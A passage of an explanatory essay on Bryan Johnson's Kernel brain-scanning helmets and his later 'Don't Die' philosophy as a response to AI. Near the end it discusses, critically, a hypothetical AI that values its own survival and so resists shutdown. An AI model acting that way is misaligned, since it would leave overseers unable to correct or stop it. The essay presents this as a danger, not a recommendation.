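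*How much do time-domain functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) moments improve estimation* reports recordings from six people who wore Flow while looking at a blank screen. The helmet had 2,206 channels, each a pairing of one light source with one detector. Light travelling between the two tends to pass through deeper tissue when they are further apart. Nearly three quarters of the shortest channels gave usable data, but only 5.6% of the longest did, partly because of hair and poor contact with the head. The longest group contained 1,380 channels, of which about 77 worked on average, so a high channel count is a poor guide to how much of the brain a helmet can measure.

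Kernel released a second version, Flow2, in October 2023. Barbella (2023) reported that it combines TD-fNIRS with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. This activity changes much faster than the blood signal that TD-fNIRS measures.

| | Flow | Flow2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 52 | 40 |
| Light sources per module | 1 | 3 |
| Detectors per module | 6 | 6, plus one that monitors the lasers |
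| Channels up to 60 mm long | 2,206 | 3,583 |
| Whole-head readings per second | 7.1 | 3.76 |

The extra detector records the laser pulse before the light enters the head, so software can correct for drift when the temperature or voltage changes. Cosan Lab, a research group that wants to record several people's brains while they interact, is evaluating Flow2 independently. Its site explains the technology but reports no results so far. Kernel's own researchers measured 49 healthy people repeatedly with different Flow2 headsets, at rest and during a sensory task and a cognitive task, to check that the readings were repeatable.

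### What Kernel sells

In October 2020 Johnson planned to give away 10 of the first 50 Flow headsets and sell the other 40 to selected applicants for $5,000 each, according to Neurotech Reports' *Kernel Team Showcases New Flow Headset and Recruits Early Adopters* (2020). He thought he could eventually get the cost well below $1,000. In 2021 he told Bloomberg that he wanted a helmet in every American household by 2030, at about the price of a smartphone.

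The price of Kernel's helmets has risen. Customers paid $50,000 in 2021, and Kernel's *Precision Brain Measurement* lists Flow2 at $117,200 before taxes and shipping. The comparison is not exact, because the early price was a special offer and Flow2 is a more complex machine, but households do not buy a device at that price. Kernel also sells development kits, starting at $15,600 for three modules, and help with designing and analysing studies. It says its users include "dozens" of research organisations and clinics.

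Much of Kernel's work is now medical. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a trial that used Flow to monitor how ketamine affects patients' brains. Kernel (2024) described research on dementia and a trial with people starting treatment for major depression, either with esketamine (a nasal spray related to ketamine) or with magnetic stimulation of the brain. The researchers wanted to learn whether a scan before treatment can predict who will benefit. *A compact time-domain diffuse optical tomography system for cortical neuroimaging*, a 2025 paper, explains that clinics might want such a device because existing brain scans are expensive and hard to get, and doctors have little objective data to help them choose a psychiatric treatment.

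If the depression trial succeeds, it could spare patients months on a drug that does not work for them, a medical benefit that would have little to do with AI.

Johnson's current role at Kernel is unclear. The Psychedelic Podcast's *Blueprint for Longevity*, from 2023 or later, still introduced him as Kernel's founder and chief executive, but by then he was best known for his longevity project.

### A coach that reads the brain

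Johnson thought a helmet could still help people keep pace with AI. On The Jordan Harbinger Show in 2019, he described a closed loop in which the interface would have a record of a person's normal brain activity, and machine-learning software would use the readings to coach them.

His example was a 12-year-old girl about to take a maths test. He said she would do better if somebody told her beforehand that girls are as good at maths as boys, and that software could find more sophisticated ways to help. He also imagined a coach that would suggest subjects to two people in conversation and warn each about habits that irritated the other.

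But a teacher can encourage a child before a test without a helmet. For the helmet to add anything, its brain data would have to help the software choose better advice than a good teacher would give, or than ordinary software could give from the child's answers.

Kernel made a larger claim in its 2020 funding announcement, which spoke of "compounded, closed-loop human improvement". Johnson needed improvements to compound if humans were to keep pace with AI, but the announcement did not explain how they would. A coach might help people sleep better, concentrate longer and avoid familiar mistakes, but such gains probably level off once a person is regularly at their best.

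Flow's signals are also too slow for some of what Johnson wanted. He had talked of software that detects within a tenth of a second when a listener has made up their mind. Flow2 needs more than a quarter of a second to take one measurement across the head, and the blood response lags behind brain activity by seconds. The EEG sensors could react in time, but Kernel had said in 2020 that EEG lacked the signal quality to advance neuroscience.

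Flow also measures only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It cannot reach the hippocampus, where Kernel's first implant was supposed to restore memory. The helmet does not put information into the brain, so the wearer has to see or hear any advice, as with a phone.

The helmet's data might also improve AI. Kernel's 2020 announcements listed better AI among the uses of its brain data, and Johnson suggested to Fridman that GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, could learn manners from people's brain responses. This could help with alignment if brain activity showed what people want more accurately than their words do. It would not help people keep pace with AI, because the same data would make AI better.

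Kernel has shown that it can connect brain readings to AI software in real time. For a 2025 demonstration at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Kernel and the chipmaker Nvidia trained a simple model to tell whether the wearer was hearing language or noise. Visitors could put on the headset in less than three minutes and watch the result. This is the first half of a closed loop, which would also use the reading to help the wearer do something better.

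The closest thing to a test of Johnson's idea was an internal study he described to Fridman. He and 13 colleagues did four mental tasks over 13 sessions, and he compared the results with his sleep. In his own data, brain activity linked to impulse control correlated with how well he had slept. This result comes from one person, and he could have learned to go to bed earlier from a sleep tracker alone.

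Kernel does not appear to have published any test of whether Flow improves healthy people's thinking. Such a test would not be hard to design. One group could receive coaching based on their own brain activity, and a second group the same kind of coaching based on someone else's recordings. If both groups did equally well on new tasks a few weeks later, the brain readings would have added nothing.

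## How Johnson's case about AI moved from better brains to "Don't Die"

In 2021, while Kernel was shipping its first helmets, Johnson started Blueprint, a project to slow his own ageing. In March 2024 he said on 20VC, Harry Stebbings's venture capital podcast, that he had measured all his organs, consulted the scientific literature and, with his team, made what he calls an algorithm. It determines what and when he eats and when he goes to bed, and he has agreed not to deviate from it.

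Johnson called this an "analog version", since no computer inside his body was making the decisions. It sounds much like following a very strict doctor's orders. He used to overeat in the evening and could not stop himself, so he judged himself "not qualified to manage my own wellbeing". He extended this verdict to everyone, arguing that because people shorten their own lives, kill each other and damage the planet, "the human race is no longer qualified to manage our affairs".

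Stebbings asked how Johnson knew that the algorithm did not rest on bad science, given that people once thought smoking was healthy. Johnson said it was likely wrong, but still better than what he had been doing before. That is a fair defence of a diet but a weaker one of rules for a whole society, because Johnson could check his rules against hundreds of measurements of his body, and nobody has agreed on how to measure the health of a civilisation.

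### How AI became the reason

Johnson tied survival to AI in July 2023, when he presented four principles at a Fortune conference: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and "don't underestimate aligning with AI". Payton (2023) reports in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again* that he said nothing else mattered. The wording left it unclear whether people should adapt to AI or AI to people. By the 20VC interview, the last principle had become "align AI with don't die", which requires AI to do the adapting.

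In early 2025 he told Weiss, in *How Not to Die in 2025*, that people would remember the start of the century for two events, the birth of superintelligence and the discovery of how not to die. He added that humanity would survive or perish well before he reached the end of a normal lifespan. Later that year he told MIT Technology Review that he was founding a Don't Die religion. In the same interview, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported, he said advances in AI were making people "reimagine what it means to be human". In November he told Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that AI was "entirely the reason" for what he was doing.

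Johnson and Kernel were discussing AI by 2016, which refutes the suspicion of some sceptics who had followed Kernel that he attached AI to his longevity project late. It does not refute their other suspicion, that he might simply be a very rich man afraid of dying. In August 2016 Kernel was setting "human intelligence" beside AI. That October he published an essay in TechCrunch called "The Combination of Human and Artificial Intelligence Will Define Humanity's Future", which is listed in the bibliography of *Born in Time to Live*. Two years later he told Ford that people could not unlock the secrets of the brain without AI. According to Rude Vulture's *AI Will Give Humanity an Identity Crisis, Longevity Guru Bryan Johnson Predicts*, Johnson dates his concern to a 2016 talk in which he showed a graph of AI's progress heading "up and to the right".

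So he was worried about AI at least five years before Blueprint. The newer idea is that staying alive is the answer to it. None of the seven steps in his 2018 plan for humanity was about living longer. When the Bankless hosts asked about Blueprint, he gave a personal motive for starting it. As a young entrepreneur he had slept little, eaten badly and become depressed, and after selling his company he hired doctors to help him recover. In that account he described AI as a tool for processing his measurements, not as a danger he was responding to. Blueprint's purpose may have changed since then, but "entirely" is hard to accept as a description of how it began.

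Johnson replies that health was never the main point. He called it "a language to communicate a new moral philosophy", according to Rude Vulture. When Weiss told him that some longevity scientists consider his methods unscientific, he answered that he was trying to solve for human existence and for intelligence in the galaxy, not to "solve for a Nature paper". This also makes Don't Die hard to refute, because a trial showing that his regimen does not slow ageing would not count against the philosophy.

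His business interests don't settle the matter. Religion Watch's *On/File* reported in August 2025 that he planned to expand from biohacking into an organised spiritual practice, but he also kept building his company, Blueprint. By November, according to the Bankless hosts, he had raised $60 million to bring it to a wider public.

### From one body to all intelligence

Johnson begins the new argument by asking his listeners to imagine questioning *Homo erectus*, an early human, a million years ago. It could have told them where to find food and danger, but it could not have predicted antibiotics or radio. He thinks people today are just as unable to predict what AI will bring. *I Dined with Bryan Johnson and Didn't Die* compares this to Ray Kurzweil's singularity, the idea that accelerating technology will soon make the future impossible to imagine.

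Johnson reasons that if people cannot foresee the future, they cannot sensibly say what they want from it, except that nobody wants to die right now. He would make that shared wish the highest value, above profit, status and power, which he thinks people currently pursue even when doing so harms their health.

His body is the first demonstration. Under Blueprint, he follows rules that serve a single aim, even when he feels like doing something else. On 20VC he imagined similar systems running in every person, in the management of the planet and in AI, and reconciling their needs faster than any mind could follow. He called the result a "computational mesh of goal alignment" and said it was inevitable. But people would have to go first, and on Bankless he suggested that they practise Don't Die "as examples to AI".

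Johnson also made a more modest claim, that a shared commitment to existence might steady people as AI takes away the work and status on which they build their identities. In an interview reported by Rude Vulture, he warned of a "coming psychosis" from this loss. His father, a legal professional in his early seventies, could not keep up with the new tools and felt he had lost his worth. Johnson's claim doesn't require an AI to adopt any goal, and researchers could test it by following people who join his groups.

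### What changed since Kernel

Johnson used to argue that people had to think much better or AI would leave them behind. By 2024 he had given up on keeping pace with AI, the goal for which he founded Kernel. He told Stebbings that AI would become the better keeper of knowledge and would make discoveries so fast that "we will be unable to keep up."

This is an improvement in one respect, because a one-time boost to the brain loses its value as AI gets better, whereas a goal that an AI really shared could keep protecting people however capable the AI became. The break with his earlier views is only partial. In 2018 he already hoped that enhancing people's brains would change what they want and give them better goals, but now he asks them to change their goals directly.

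Johnson also changed his mind about who should be in charge. In 2016 Kernel wanted people to keep and expand their "authorial power". On 20VC, he objected even to people's control over their own mornings. Someone sets an alarm for six, and at six a different version of that person hits snooze. He imagined an inner democracy in which the present self would have one vote among thousands of future selves. Since future selves cannot vote, software would have to predict their wishes, and whoever controlled the predictions would control the outcome of the vote.

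Johnson chose his own algorithm and can abandon it. When Stebbings asked whether he imposed it on his children, he said no, they made their own choices. That answer is hard to reconcile with the view that people are unqualified to run their affairs. If he thinks consent matters for his family, it should matter for everyone else, and a system that manages the whole species would need a way for people to refuse it.

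By October 2026 Johnson was also more cautious about AI. "I would never trust my health to an AI," he told Mills (2026), in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*, because today's systems are "brilliant and dumb" and make stupid mistakes. Yet he also said that he had collected 4.2 billion data points about his body and that no human could master them. Less than a year earlier, on Bankless, he had said he aimed to give his measurements to AI and follow the protocol it returned.

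These statements are consistent if he uses AI to interpret the data, has people check the advice, and expects to hand over more as the systems improve. That would be sensible, but it leaves a gap in his larger argument, because he thinks people are no longer qualified to govern and AI is not yet reliable enough to replace them. Mills asked whether he was comfortable with a few AI chief executives deciding the fate of the world. He replied that humans had never run things in a way that should make anyone comfortable, and that "we might be able to pull this one off".

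Neural interfaces have almost disappeared from Johnson's case about AI. At Kernel, they were how people would keep up with it. On Bankless, a host described a future in which some people have brain chips and edited genes and live for centuries, while the rest become an underclass. Johnson answered that the danger was carrying today's pursuit of power, wealth and status into that future. He did not mention Kernel or say whether the chips would help people live with AI. When the other host asked whether he expected to fuse with machines, he said he had no idea.

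Mills reports that Johnson is training AI agents on his brain and personality, and that he is open to continuing as an agent if his body fails, though he would much prefer to keep living as he is. Brain data would then help to preserve a person rather than make that person more intelligent.

### Whether people would agree

Johnson himself gives exceptions to his premise that nobody wants to die right now. He told Stebbings that he was frightened because he shared the planet with "a bunch of people who do" want to die, and he mentioned soldiers willing to give their lives for their country. He may mean that such people have absorbed bad ideas. In that case, however, he has to persuade them to put the wish to live first and cannot treat it as common ground.

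Even a universal wish to survive would not bring peace, because two rival countries that want only to survive can still build weapons out of fear that the other will strike. Stebbings raised a similar problem when he asked what would happen if one nation refused to take part and pressed the button. Johnson responded with his picture of aligned systems everywhere, a world where the problem is already gone, but he did not explain how to get there.

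The human body is a poor model for this kind of cooperation. Its cells carry almost the same genes and usually die together, so they have far more reason to cooperate than countries or companies do. Johnson could also impose his rules on his body because he alone had authority over it. No one has that authority over humanity, and many people would fight anyone who tried to acquire it.

Johnson expects an event to change people's minds, perhaps a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. He told Bankless that the world shut down "on a dime" in the first month of COVID, and that this proved how badly people want to live. But he added that they were soon fighting over shutdowns and vaccines. They still wanted to live but disagreed about how. A frightening AI accident could divide people in the same way, with some demanding a halt and others demanding that their own country build a stronger system first.

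### Whether an AI would adopt the goal

Even if people did agree, they would still face the problem of alignment. Setting an example might help a little, since language models learn from what people write and a society that put survival first would write differently. But a model can learn to describe a value accurately without acting on it.

BroBible's *Tech Multimillionaire Who Is Trying To Live Forever Is Starting His Own Religion* quotes an exchange in which MIT Technology Review asked Johnson how he would make sure that AI models protect human life. He said he was discussing this with many AI researchers, and suggested giving groups of AIs values that would lead them to settle conflicts without killing people, other AIs or the planet. Alignment researchers are trying to find out how to instil such values reliably. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Technology Review jumps the shark*,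 complained that the interview never discussed how a new religion would do anything substantial about the risks of superintelligent AI.

The Bankless hosts gave Johnson another chance to explain by bringing up Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a misaligned AI to kill everyone, and asking whether Don't Die would prevent that. Johnson called Yudkowsky an earnest friend, said nobody knew whether he was right, and went back to talking about *Homo erectus*.

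The goal itself also poses a danger. Johnson told Bankless that a superintelligent being has only one enemy, entropy (the tendency of ordered things to fall apart), and that it would try not to die. An AI that valued its own existence above all else would have a strong reason to resist being switched off. People need an AI that protects human lives and accepts being shut down. Johnson could limit the goal to human survival, but in his answer to MIT Technology Review he counted the death of an AI among the outcomes to avoid.

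### What survival leaves out

If existence is the highest value, even a small reduction in the risk of death outweighs any loss of freedom or pleasure. An AI could follow that rule by keeping everyone indoors under constant medical supervision. One of the Bankless hosts said he valued freedom most. Johnson answered that freedom belongs to the present moral framework and that earlier societies had not always held it sacred. He is right about the history, but that is not a reason to rank freedom below survival now.

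He then invited the hosts to imagine an existence with "nowhere to go, nothing to do, no one to become". One of them said it felt like jail. Johnson said that was why the exercise was useful and asked whether they were open-minded enough to try it for a month. But someone who tried it and hated it would need a standard other than survival to explain what was wrong with it.

Johnson's best reply is that survival comes first. The hosts worried that rulers who never died would keep power for centuries, and that their fortunes would grow without limit. Johnson suggested term limits and periodic wealth taxes, and said he would rather have those problems than be dead. There is a good case for preventing extinction first, because it is permanent. But his reply works only if the survivors can still fix everything else, and he admitted in the same answer that AI might run much of society and leave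 people with less power. If a superintelligence will be hard to correct later, people have to decide what else they value before they give it a goal.

Survival can also mean the survival of one person or of the species, and Johnson told Bankless that he meant both. AI can bring the two into conflict. In December 2025 he called immortality by 2039 a "reasonable target", largely because of AI, but admitted that his team did not know how to achieve it (Royle, 2025, *Tech CEO Bryan Johnson says he'll make humans immortal by 2039*). The following October he told Mills that no human knows enough to say whether AI is leading to utopia, dystopia or extinction. Someone who holds both views could use "Don't Die" to argue for developing AI quickly, so that it can cure ageing before he dies, or slowly, so that it does not kill everyone.
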